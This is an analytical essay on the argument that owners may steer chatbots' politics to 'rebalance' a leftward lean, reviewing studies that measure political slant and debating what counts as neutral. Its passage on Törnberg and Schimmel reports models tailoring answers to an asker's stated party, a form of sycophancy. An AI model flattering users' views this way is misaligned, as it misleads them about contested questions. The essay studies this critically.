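# Rebalancing as a justification for owners who steer the politics of AI models

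## What the rebalancing argument claims

In December 2023 Elon Musk promised to shift the chatbot Grok "closer to politically neutral". Musk owns xAI, which makes Grok, and had presented the chatbot as an alternative to OpenAI's ChatGPT, which he considered too left-wing. Within two weeks of Grok's release to paying subscribers, some right-wing users complained that it gave much the same answers as ChatGPT. David Rozado, an academic in New Zealand who tests chatbots for political bias, had tested Grok with his questionnaires, and a chart of one result placed it further left than some of his other tests did. Musk said the chart was exaggerated but made his promise anyway. Reporting for the Washington Post in *Elon Musk promised an anti-‘woke’ chatbot. It’s not going as planned*, Oremus asked what xAI would change and whether the change would bias Grok in the way Musk had accused OpenAI of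 biasing ChatGPT, but Musk did not respond.

Such promises rest on the rebalancing argument, which holds that a model already leans to one side, so steering it the other way restores balance rather than imposing a view. Musk is its best-known proponent, but parts of it are widely accepted. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement of a new family of models, said that all leading language models have historically leaned left on debated topics and that Meta aimed to remove the bias from its own. The idea entered United States policy in July 2025 through Executive Order 14319, under which chatbots must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", as quoted in Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*.

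Spelled out, the argument has five premises.

1. Mainstream models lean one way. A lean is a measured tendency of a model's answers to favour one political side, relative to a baseline, which is the point that the measurement counts as neutral. Present-day holders say that the lean is to the left.
2. There is a neutral point, and a model that has departed from it can return.
3. The lean is there because of someone's choices.
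4. Steering the model back brings it to the neutral point or, failing that, offsets the other models.
5. The owner may do the steering. The owner is the person or small group with the final say over how a company trains and instructs its model.

The rebalancing argument gets most of its moral force from the premise that someone chose to give the model its lean. If OpenAI's staff put a view into ChatGPT, removing it looks like repair, but if nobody did, the owner who steers is the first person to shape the model's politics on purpose. Musk has offered both explanations. In April 2023 he accused OpenAI's programmers of "training the AI to lie", yet when Grok showed a similar lean he blamed the internet, which he called "overrun with woke nonsense". Rozado told Oremus that the two models had probably learned from similar text, which would explain both results without any intent at OpenAI. A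 defender of the argument can reply that selecting the text and accepting the outcome are also choices. That's fair, but it reduces the charge from imposing a view to letting one stand, which applies to xAI in 2023 as much as to OpenAI.

Social Media Today reported that in July 2025 Musk complained that the left writes far more online than the right and that "there is not much in the middle". If he is right, a model cannot become neutral by averaging its training data, so somebody has to decide what the neutral answer is and make the model give it.

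### Three places where a model's politics can change

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from a large amount of text and writes its answers a word or part of a word at a time.

The first place an owner can change a model's politics is its training text. The model learns by repeatedly predicting what comes next in web pages, books and other documents. Millions of people wrote these for their own reasons, but the developer decides what to gather, what to filter out and what to weight more heavily. Very little of this text is political. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training text of three models whose data are public and classified, on average, only 5.4% of the documents as leaning left or right. To change a model's politics at this stage, an owner must find that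 small share and then train the model again, which is slower and more expensive than any other route.

Fine-tuning is further training that shapes how the model answers, after it has learned from the large body of text. Developers show it sample conversations, then pairs of answers of which one is better, until it produces the sort of reply they want. This takes far less material. For OLMo 3, which Ceron and colleagues examined, the main training text takes up 4.05 terabytes, the sample conversations 3 gigabytes and the answer pairs 810 megabytes, so the fine-tuning material is less than a thousandth the size of the main text. The developer selects all of the fine-tuning material and writes the rules for the people who judge answers. OpenAI said in February 2023 that it instructed these reviewers in its guidelines not to favour any political group, and that biases were "bugs, not features",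 according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's anti-woke chatbot "Grok" is too woke for its audience*. If a company lets people download the finished model, as Meta does with Llama, outsiders can fine-tune their own copies.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the operator gives the model before the user's question. xAI writes the prompt for Grok on X, but a business that builds a product on another company's model usually writes its own. Fortune (2025) reported that a new prompt changes the model's behaviour quickly, without a full update. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such a system responds. Many operators keep their prompts private, but xAI promised to publish Grok's in May 2025, after what it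 described as an unauthorised modification that forced a particular answer on a political topic. Outsiders could therefore read the new instructions xAI gave Grok that July.

These differences affect who put the lean there, because training text can tilt a model without anyone deciding that it should, while someone has to write a system prompt. Some proponents of the argument make the same distinction. In The Blaze's *Trump and Elon want TRUTH online. AI feeds on bias*, Pasha Kamyshev tells a conservative readership that developers push models leftward in fine-tuning, but that undoing this would reveal no "magic objective base layer", because he thinks most of the slant is in the text. His remedy is for people to write and curate better data, which would take much longer than editing a prompt.

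### The case for steering

The usual complaint against counter-steering, which means deliberately changing a model to move its answers away from an alleged lean, is that it puts the owner's politics into the model. Defenders of rebalancing can accept this and still argue that an owner who finds a lean and leaves it alone has also made a choice, and can't claim to have stayed out of politics. Andrew Torba, who runs the right-wing social network Gab, wrote that every chatbot "carries the bias of its creators", in a post that downes.ca excerpts. Torba is a partisan, but people with no stake in his product accept much of his point. Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor at Binghamton University, told Czopek that every model reflects some set of ideals or preferences. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) go further in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, arguing that moderate views are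 a political position like any other, so there is no neutral point between left and right, and doing nothing implicitly favours whichever side is already stronger.

The holder also argues that the tilt does harm, because if the few chatbots that most people use all tilt the same way, their users have little chance to notice it, let alone argue with it. David Bozell, president of the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, told Fox News that chatbots were the next phase of media bias and that people could not trust them. The classic statement of the underlying worry is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought that prevailing opinions usually hold part of the truth but pass for the whole, and that while this is so, it is better for the neglected part to have "one-sided asserters too". He feared the quiet suppression of a half-truth much more than open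 conflict between half-truths. He also held that on the great open questions of politics, the minority opinion deserves more encouragement.

Anyone who thinks that a company can stay neutral by leaving its model alone has to answer this argument. But if no model is neutral, the owner cannot promise to return one to neutrality either. Fisher and colleagues respond with an idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who treats neutrality as a matter of degree, so that a model can be more or less neutral even if none is perfectly so. Musk's phrase "closer to" fits this idea well. An owner who tries to bring a model closer to neutrality still has to decide which way to move it and where to stop, and both decisions depend on the baseline.

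Mill also supports the rebalancing argument less than he first appears to. He thought very few people are impartial enough to balance opposing views correctly, so he relied on a struggle between opponents instead. He said the person who benefits is the calm bystander who hears both sides. This reasoning supports a rival model with a different outlook, provided that people consult it alongside the others. It doesn't support an owner who says he has balanced one model correctly, and it does little for a user who only ever asks one chatbot.

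### Four claims that holders run together

In December 2022 a Twitter user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to "turn off the woke settings for GPT". Musk replied that training an AI to be woke meant training it to lie, and that the danger was "deadly" (Fortune, 2023). He had answered a request for a different setting with a charge of falsehood. Much of the debate shifts between complaints in the same way, and four claims in particular need separating.

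| Claim | Evidence it needs | Remedy it licenses |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong on facts | A check of its answers against the best available record, question by question | Correct the wrong answers, whichever side gains |
| The model should take no side | Contested questions on which it argues for one side only | Arguments from both sides, or no answer, on those questions |
| The model should lean the other way to offset others | The leans of all widely used models, and proof that people hear more than one | A rival model that declares its lean |
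| Users should be able to choose | What users want, and whether they can find and understand the options | Settings in the user's hands, or several models to pick from |

Some complaints of political bias are about correct answers. An early complaint about Grok came from an anti-vaccine influencer who asked it why vaccines cause autism and was told that they don't. In *The Road to MechaHitler*, the economist Paul Krugman treats such cases as typical. He argues that on climate and economic policy, chatbots mostly summarise informed opinion, which Republicans hear as left-wing because their party has moved away from it. Where he's right, steering the model makes it less accurate. His argument doesn't apply to questions of value that expert consensus can't settle, such as how to weigh border control against the needs of refugees. A model can also be accurate and still favour one side because,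 as Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, a speaker can mislead using only true statements, by leaving some out or cherry-picking examples.

Meta's announcement is a fairly clear example of the claim that a model should take no side. The company wanted Llama to be able to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue". It reported that unequal refusals had fallen below 1% on a set of debated questions, and that the new model gave strongly slanted answers half as often as the previous one. Meta ran these tests itself and gave no absolute figure for the slanted answers, but the results are the right kind of evidence for the claim.

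xAI's publicity for a later version, Grok 4.20, shows what happens when the claims merge. Musk praised it as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" when someone asks whether America is on stolen land. Grok had said no, ChatGPT and Claude had said yes, and Gemini had called the matter complex. A company spokesperson told Fox News that Grok was the only "non-woke" AI and that xAI had built it to pursue "maximum truth". If the complaint against other models is that they take sides, Gemini came nearest to meeting it. Grok's flat no could be defended as a correction of fact, which would need an argument about land and treaties, or as an offset to ChatGPT and Claude, which would mean admitting a lean. The word "truth" spares xAI from saying which.

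Torba is more candid. In an email that the Blue Square Alliance quotes, he advertises Gab's chatbot Arya as the only model that consistently tests in the right-wing quadrant of the political compass, a popular quiz, and calls this a "foundational feature". Arya is a counterweight, a model that leans one way to offset models that lean the other way, and his advertising makes clear that it isn't neutral. Fisher and colleagues treat variety among models as one possible way to approximate neutrality, provided people know each model's bias, and they note that such disclosure is uncommon.

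User choice removes the need to find a single right setting, because each person picks their own. But Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their own views, so a chatbot that adapts to its user's politics may satisfy everyone while exposing them to less disagreement. An owner who invokes user choice also has to let users control the setting. Changing the default for everyone is the owner's decision, even if many users like the result.

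Evidence for one of these claims does not support the next. If ChatGPT argues only the left-wing case on a tax question, that is a reason for it to include the right-wing case too. It doesn't show that ChatGPT got a fact wrong, and it gives no reason to make Grok argue only the right-wing case unless many people ask both models.

### Straightening a bent stick

The idea of correcting a fault by pulling against it goes back at least to Aristotle. In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes virtue as a mean between excess and deficiency. Because the mean is hard to hit, he recommends, as a second-best method, that people notice which extreme attracts them and drag themselves towards the opposite one, as if straightening a bent stick.

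Aristotle meant this as advice about one's own character. He thought people can tell which way they err from what gives them pleasure, and that they should guard most against pleasant things because nobody judges those impartially. An owner who moves a model towards opinions he already holds is moving it in the direction that pleases him. The advice would apply more naturally to an owner who found that his model agreed with him too often.

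The method also assumes that one knows what straight is. Anyone can check a stick by looking along it. Aristotle thought conduct was harder to judge, and he remarks in the same chapter that only someone who knows how can find the middle of a circle. A model's politics are harder still, because people on the left and right can read the same answer and disagree about whether it is biased at all.

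## Whether mainstream models lean to one side

Researchers have tested chatbots for political lean in several ways, and most have found a lean to the left. They agree less about how large it is and whether it appears in ordinary conversation. An owner who wants to restore balance needs to know how far to move the model, and a lean that appears only under test conditions may not be worth correcting.

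### Quizzes made for people

The oldest method is to give a chatbot a political quiz written for people. The researcher makes the model choose one of the quiz's fixed answers to each statement, then scores the choices with the quiz's own formula. The Political Compass Test, the quiz in Torba's advertising for Arya, has 62 statements, each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Its formula turns the answers into a position on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

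In a 2024 study, Rozado, whose chart of Grok preceded Musk's promise, gave eleven such tests to 24 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. According to *A.I. IS left-wing and biased against conservatives, study confirms* (2024), a summary by AllSides, a company that rates news outlets for bias, all the models gave largely "Progressive", "Democratic" and "Green" answers.

Developers have since replaced those models, but later tests give similar results. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.3% of models fell in the libertarian-left quarter of the compass, as cited in Barmettler's *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026). For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave quizzes to seven chatbots, two of them openly political. They reported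 that only Grok had changed much in response to the new politics in Washington.

A model's result on a political quiz can depend on how the researcher words the instructions or labels the answers. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass to eight models under 300 configurations, varying the language, the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options. Most models scored libertarian-left on average, but the wording, language and format changed their scores considerably.

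According to Barmettler, Sakhawat and colleagues got a more reassuring result, with the choice of model explaining over 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing less than 2%. The results may differ because the studies tested different models. Debevc and colleagues compared only two families, Gemma and Qwen, so their models probably differed less from one another.

Debevc and colleagues also worked out the quiz's hidden scoring formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers to its website. A model that answers at random ends up, on average, in the centre of the chart. Some of the smallest models scored near the centre, most likely because they were barely responding to the content of the statements. An owner who adjusts a model until it scores zero can't tell from the score whether the model is moderate or just inconsistent.

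*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) counts 36 statements in the quiz where agreeing is right-wing and 20 where it is left-wing. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would therefore score somewhat to the right, but the models in the study scored clearly to the left.

### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test that let models answer in their own words but limited each answer to 30 words. According to Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), a Hungarian report on the test, the Post asked more than two dozen questions and took its method from earlier work by researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth. It switched off personalisation, so the models had no information about the person asking. A reporter then read the answers and recorded whether each one contained a left-leaning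 position, a right-leaning position or both. The Post also checked that the models answered consistently, according to the passages quoted in Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

A one-sided answer gives only left-leaning or only right-leaning arguments, and a two-sided answer gives both. The net lean is the share of one-sided left answers minus the share of one-sided right answers, in percentage points. The table uses the shares that Mediaite reported and the model versions named in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

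| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides | Net lean to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | 63 |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% | 43 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% | 7 |

Every model, even Arya, gave more left-only than right-only answers, but the models varied widely in how often they gave one-sided answers at all. GPT-5.5 did so most of the time and Gemini almost never did, so "mainstream models lean left" describes the group but not every model in it.

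Grok and Gemini have the same net lean, and Mediaite called them by far the most balanced. But Gemini nearly always presents both sides of a political question, while Grok presents only one side almost three times in four. Grok's net lean is low because its right-only answers on some topics cancel its left-only answers on others. The Decoder reports, for example, that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights. Someone who asks only about trans rights therefore gets a one-sided answer, even though Grok leans left on some other topics.

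The percentages are all consistent with a set of 30 questions, so each answer is worth a little over three points. That would mean Grok gave 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only ones, a difference so small that another set of questions could easily reverse it. GPT-5.5, by contrast, gave 24 left-only answers and one right-only answer. The gap between Arya and Claude is two answers, which is also too small to mean much.

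The examples the press picked out are mostly questions of value. GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and government health insurance for everyone. Világgazdaság reports that GPT-5.5 also supported revisiting Citizens United, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that allowed companies and unions to spend on political campaigns, while other models gave several views. Both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Only Gemini offered an argument for the United States conquering new territory, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy.

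The Decoder objects that the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. Krugman's point about correct answers may well apply to those topics, but it does little to explain GPT-5.5's answers on taxes, health insurance or campaign spending.

Other critics object to the format. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the Post forced models to answer in 30 words of simple English, which hardly any real user asks for. These conditions are unusual, but they don't make a two-sided answer impossible, since Gemini gave one 93% of the time. All six models worked under the same limit, so the comparison between them is fair. The limit probably does raise the share of one-sided answers, because a model that might set out both cases in a page has to pick one when it has room for little more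 than one argument. The 80% therefore shows which side GPT-5.5 favours when space is short, not the share of slanted answers that ChatGPT's users receive.

### How Democrats and Republicans rate the answers

Readers may also doubt the judgement of a reporter who scores the answers. In 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth, with Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford, published a study in which ordinary Americans did the judging. They collected answers from 24 models to 30 political questions, removed the models' names, and had people compare the answers in pairs for partisan slant. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), an announcement from Westwood's research group, Polarization Research Lab, reports 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people.

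On 18 of the 30 questions, Republican and Democratic users each rated almost every model's answer as left-leaning, according to Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, an article for Stanford's business school. Republicans saw a stronger slant and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence of a lean, because Democrats have no obvious reason to find left-wing bias in a chatbot, while Republicans might be expected to find it whatever the chatbot wrote.

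In one answer that users rated as left-leaning, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that the United States should abolish the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. Nothing in the answer is false, but it left out victims' families and the question of whether executions deter murder, which is the kind of omission Stray had in mind.

Ratings like these measure how slanted an answer seems, and Hall told Harrison that answers users see as neutral may not be factually correct. He and his coauthors plan to test questions with clear factual answers, and he thinks users may see even a plain statement of fact as biased. This seriously limits the rebalancing argument, because an owner who relied on ratings alone could end up removing true statements that many people dislike.

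OpenAI's models came out as the most slanted and Google's as the least in both the user ratings and the Post's scores, but the two measures differ on the models in between. In 2025 users' average rating of DeepSeek's models was statistically indistinguishable from neutral, yet a year later DeepSeek V4 Pro gave left-only answers 70% of the time. Users also rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, whereas Grok 4.3 has almost no net lean. Companies had released new models in the meantime, and a reader's sense of slant isn't the same as a count of which sides appear, so it is hard to say how much either model family moved. An owner who cites the lean of rival models to justify steering needs a recent measurement of those models.

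Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tested a remedy, a short instruction to be neutral that didn't name a side to move towards. It made the answers seem noticeably less left-leaning, especially to Republicans, and users also rated the answers as better.

### Votes on real proposals

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) tested models on motions that parliaments had voted on, instead of the few dozen statements selected for a quiz. The motions included 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. The researchers showed each model only the part of the motion that proposes an action, without the considerations that usually come before it, and told it to answer "for" or "against". In the Spanish test it could also abstain. They then compared the model's votes with those of the parties.

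In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing, green and social-democratic parties and least with the far right. Chen and colleagues also placed the models on the economic and social scales that political scientists use to rate European parties. They fitted a formula that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. The models were centre-left on economics. Their positions on social questions were less uniform, since in the Netherlands they were closer to moderate and mildly traditional parties than to progressive ones.

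In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the models the same motions but named a party as the author, then measured how much support rose or fell. A party whose name cut support from 60% to 50% would score minus ten. Support dropped most consistently when the named party was on the right, such as the Dutch PVV, the Norwegian Progress Party or Spain's Vox, and GPT-4o mini showed the effect strongly in every country. The text of each motion stayed the same, so weaker factual support for right-wing proposals can't explain the drop. One could still argue that a party's name is information, because it hints at how the party would carry out the proposal.

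The study's weakness is its choice of models. It covers GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and several small open models, all well behind the models people were using in 2026, and it leaves out Claude, Gemini and Grok.

Barmettler tested newer models on Swiss politics and found that their lean differed between two tests. He first gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. As in earlier work, the models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referenda from 2021 to 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. He excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro from the comparison because it refused 98% of the time. The other eight generally agreed most with the Centre and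 the FDP, which sit at and just right of the political centre.

Barmettler measures the change by correlating a party's position from left to right with its agreement with the model. A value of −1 would mean that agreement falls steadily as parties get more right-wing. The average was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referenda, though none of the eight referendum values was statistically significant by itself. From the questionnaire to the referenda, agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points and with the FDP by only 6. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

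Barmettler's preferred explanation for this result is that some models look moderate because they tend to reject any change, which makes it weaker evidence that the lean disappears when models face real decisions. Left-wing parties in Switzerland recommend change more often, so a model that rejects many proposals will agree with them less often, whatever its politics. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 referenda, and it rejected progressive proposals (91%) and conservative ones (94%) at nearly the same rate. Mistral's model behaved similarly.

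The same mechanism could work in reverse on the parliamentary motions. If a model tends to answer "for", it will agree with whichever parties support the most motions, and some of its apparent lean will come from that tendency. The tendency couldn't explain why support dropped when Chen and colleagues added the name of a right-wing party, since the motions were the same.

Memory is another problem for the referendum test. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss public 97.9% of the time, a rate high enough to suggest that it may have learned the results from news reports. Where the dates allowed, Barmettler compared votes held before and after the models' release and found no significant drop in agreement with the public, but few votes took place after release. He also argues that memory couldn't explain the move to the centre, because knowing the result doesn't tell a model what any party recommended.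 But it could, because a model that repeats the results will agree most with the parties that usually win, and will look centrist if those parties are centrist.

The Swiss study gives good reason to distrust a lean measured on one questionnaire, but only weak reason to think the models are centrist. Barmettler predicts that models will also shift to the right in other countries once proposals come with concrete costs and trade-offs. The parliamentary results don't fit this prediction well, but they are hardly a fair test of it, because they come from older models voting on proposals without those details.

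### What changes when the asker names a party

Törnberg and Schimmel kept the questions fixed and changed only who seemed to be asking. In April 2026 they tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no system prompt. The questions came from a political quiz by the Pew Research Center, 1,540 items from Pew's surveys of Americans, and the Political Compass. For the survey items, they compared each model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. They measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one set of answers would have to shift along the scale to match another. The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

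All six models leaned left on all three sets of questions when they had no information about the asker. On the 500 survey items that divide the parties most, they were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of items. Törnberg and Schimmel then added a clause before the question in which the asker, "as a conservative Republican", wanted the model's view. The share of items on which the models were closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, to between 14% and 43%. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest. When the asker was a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose by 10 to 17 points, to between 85% and 93%. Measured by distance, the average move to the right was about eight times the move to the left.

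Some of this imbalance arises because models that start on the left have less room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel think the models also begin with a guess about who is asking. They asked the models which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear". With no information about that person, the models picked the Democrats' answer 75% of the time and the Republicans' 11%. When asked to describe the person, the models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. If that guess shapes the answers, a test of political bias partly records what a model produces for a presumed liberal academic. Törnberg and Schimmel caution that a model's explanation of its output may not match what produces it.

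A sceptic could say that the conservative clause works as an instruction. Someone who writes "as a conservative Republican, I want your view" might want a conservative view, and the model supplies it. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models with the strongest left lean moved furthest to the right, with a correlation of 0.80, whereas models with firm opinions should have resisted. This reply is weak because there were only six models, and a model that starts further left has to move further to reach a conservative answer, whatever makes it move.

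The smaller follow-up tests are more useful for deciding whether the lean is real. When the asker was a student doing civics homework, the answers were almost the same as when the model knew nothing about the asker. An "ordinary American" or a retiree got answers slightly further to the right, but the shift was less than a tenth of the one for a conservative Republican on the same questions. If models leaned left mainly to suit academics, a retiree should have received clearly different answers. Models do seem to lean left for people who reveal nothing about their politics, and to drop the lean very easily for people who do.

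Chatbots' tendency to agree with a user's stated politics weakens one part of the case for steering. Defenders of steering worry that chatbots press a single view on everyone, but users who say they are conservative will probably get fairly conservative answers. The models still aren't balanced, because progressives get even more progressive answers. An owner who moves the default answers to the right changes what people see when they don't state their politics, but the model still tends to agree with those who do.

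### How 0.01% and 80% can both be true

An estimate from OpenAI seems to contradict nearly all of this. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), the company estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. The Post's share of left-only answers for GPT-5.5 is at least 8,000 times as large.

Much of the gap arises because the two percentages have different denominators. OpenAI counted biased answers among all ChatGPT answers, and most people use ChatGPT for help with things like emails, recipes or code. The Post counted them only among answers to political questions that researchers had chosen for being contentious. Suppose that one ChatGPT conversation in a thousand concerned such a question, and that a tenth of the answers to those questions were biased. The overall rate would then be 0.01%, even though a user who asked such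 a question would have a one-in-ten chance of getting a biased answer.

This can't be the whole explanation. If 80% of answers to contested questions were also biased by OpenAI's standard, such questions would have to make up less than one in 8,000 of everything people ask. That is hard to believe, since many people use the chatbot to follow the news. The rate of bias on political questions in OpenAI's sample must therefore have been well below 80%. One reason is that real users seldom demand a verdict in 30 words, and many ask for an explanation or a summary, which leaves room for both sides. GPT-5.5 is also a later model than the ones OpenAI was describing.

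The scoring also differs. OpenAI had a language model judge the answers on criteria such as whether an answer presents a political opinion as the model's own or covers only one side. OpenAI wrote the criteria, supplied the judge and owns the model under test, so it could have been lenient, though this doesn't prove that it was. Language models may also be poor judges of slant. When Sakhawat and colleagues had models classify news articles by political position, the models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

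Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran a test in the same period that defined bias differently, and most models came out nearly fair. Anthropic wrote requests in pairs, one from the left and one from the right, and had AI models judge whether both were answered equally well. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% and 95% for two versions of Claude and 89% for GPT-5, with only Llama 4 far behind at 66%. Yet Grok 4 acknowledged opposing views in 34% of its answers, and the highest rate for any model was 46%. A chatbot can pass the paired test by writing equally good one-sided essays for both sides, and still favour the left when someone asks a question without hinting at the answer they want, which is what the Post tested.

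### How much of the first premise holds

The first premise is true in a limited form. When someone who hasn't revealed their politics asks most mainstream models to take a position on a contested American question, the models favour the left more often than the right. Quizzes, a newspaper's scoring and Democrats' ratings all support this, and they have different flaws. The evidence supports an owner who claims only this much, but not a critic who calls the whole complaint a right-wing invention.

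To justify rebalancing, an owner also needs to know how far a model is from the centre, and no measurement establishes that. GPT-5 moved from clearly left to clearly right when Törnberg and Schimmel added a few words about the asker, so a correction large enough to centre it for users it knows nothing about could push it well to the right for conservatives. An owner who averages over topics may end up with a model like Grok, whose slanted answers in both directions cancel out in the average. And if he relies on the lean of the industry as a whole, he has to account for Gemini, which already gave both sides almost every time in the Post's test.

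Each method also defines the middle differently, so a model can be neutral by one standard and slanted by another. The Political Compass uses the centre of a chart, Törnberg and Schimmel use the midpoint between American Democrats and Republicans, and the Post in effect uses an answer with an argument from each side.

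## What counts as balanced

A lean is measured from a baseline, so anyone who reports one has already decided where the middle is. Philosophers discuss this problem under the name of bias. In *Bias*, Kelly (2022) argues that objectionable biases are systematic departures from an objective norm or standard of correctness. According to a critical review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also titled *Bias*, Kelly distinguishes two senses of the word. People rightly criticise a biased referee for departing from a norm of impartiality, but nobody blames a biased coin for departing from the standard of a fair coin.

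Tests of chatbots measure bias in the coin's sense, because they record how far answers are from a point the researchers chose. An owner who argues for rebalancing is claiming bias in the referee's sense, a fault that someone should correct, so he has to show that models ought to be at his chosen midpoint. In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) argues against any blameless sense of "bias". If he's right, distance from a midpoint isn't bias of any kind until someone has defended the midpoint, so the owner still has to defend his.

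### Five baselines for one question

When asked whether the United States should abolish or keep the death penalty, Alibaba's model gave arguments only for abolition. The table shows how that answer scores against five possible baselines.

| Baseline | The middle on this question | Score of the abolitionist answer |
|---|---|---|
| The median American voter | Keep the death penalty | Left |
| World opinion, judged by what countries do | Carry out no executions | Roughly neutral |
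| Equal treatment of the main parties | Equally good help for either side | Neutral, if the model argues as well for keeping it on request |
| Expert consensus | None on the moral question | No score, unless the answer gets a fact wrong |
| Equal space for both sides | Arguments for and against | Left |

The median voter is the person in the middle when all of a country's voters stand in order of opinion. Most Americans support the death penalty, so the median American does too. If being neutral means matching the median voter, even an answer that gives both sides of that debate leans left, because the median voter supports one side. A model would also count as more neutral the more often it agreed with the majority. In Barmettler's test on Swiss referenda, GPT-5.4 agreed with the public almost every time and Grok only 60.4% of the time, the lowest of the eight models he compared. Grok would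 therefore count as the least neutral, although it rejected progressive and conservative proposals at nearly the same rate.

A company that sells one model in many countries might prefer to measure balance against world opinion, but it has to decide how to count that opinion. For example, most countries no longer carry out executions, while the world's four most populous countries, India, China, the United States and Indonesia, all keep the death penalty in law. Counting people instead of countries could therefore give a different midpoint. Laws are also a poor guide to what people think.

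Equal treatment applies to pairs of requests, so scoring an abolitionist answer on the death penalty requires also asking the model to argue for the death penalty. Anthropic uses this baseline, but it acknowledged that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*. The baseline works best where the parties clearly disagree. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on a selection of 20 issues and found that they disagreed mainly along liberal-conservative lines. Opinions on the death penalty were only weakly related to this divide, so "left" is a loose description of an abolitionist answer even in the United States.

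Experts can say whether executions deter murder, or at least how good the evidence is, but they can't settle whether a state may kill someone as a punishment. Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist who worked on the study of perceived slant, told Harrison that people may agree about the basic facts of the death penalty and still disagree about which values matter most.

Equal space is the easiest baseline to apply, and ordinary readers seem to recognise it. In the same study, a Google model's answer included strong arguments from both sides and a note that the states remain divided, and users rated it as neutral. American broadcasters once worked under a looser version of this rule. Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the Fairness Doctrine of 1949 required stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Many people believe stations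 responded by avoiding controversy. The government repealed the rule in 1987.

Wikipedia gives each significant view proportionate rather than equal space. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) adapts this rule for its own test of neutrality and adds that an article should not exaggerate fringe views. Proportionate space keeps a fringe view from getting half the page, but someone has to decide how much weight each view deserves. Weights based on public support make the median voter the standard of balance again, and weights based on scholarship do the same for experts.

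The choice of baseline can determine the result of a bias test. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 political news reports from centrist outlets, then measured whether each summary was closer to left-leaning or right-leaning coverage of the same event. The models scored as mostly neutral, but a faithful summary of a centrist article will be near the middle whatever the model's politics.

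Multiple-choice quizzes have the opposite problem. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) points out that they rule out a balanced answer, so the left lean in their results may come from the format. When the model in that study could write freely, it gave several perspectives in reply to all 84 prompts. This is a good reason not to treat a quiz score as a measure of how a model normally writes. But the format doesn't explain the whole lean, since the Post and Hall's group also found a left lean when they let models write their own answers.

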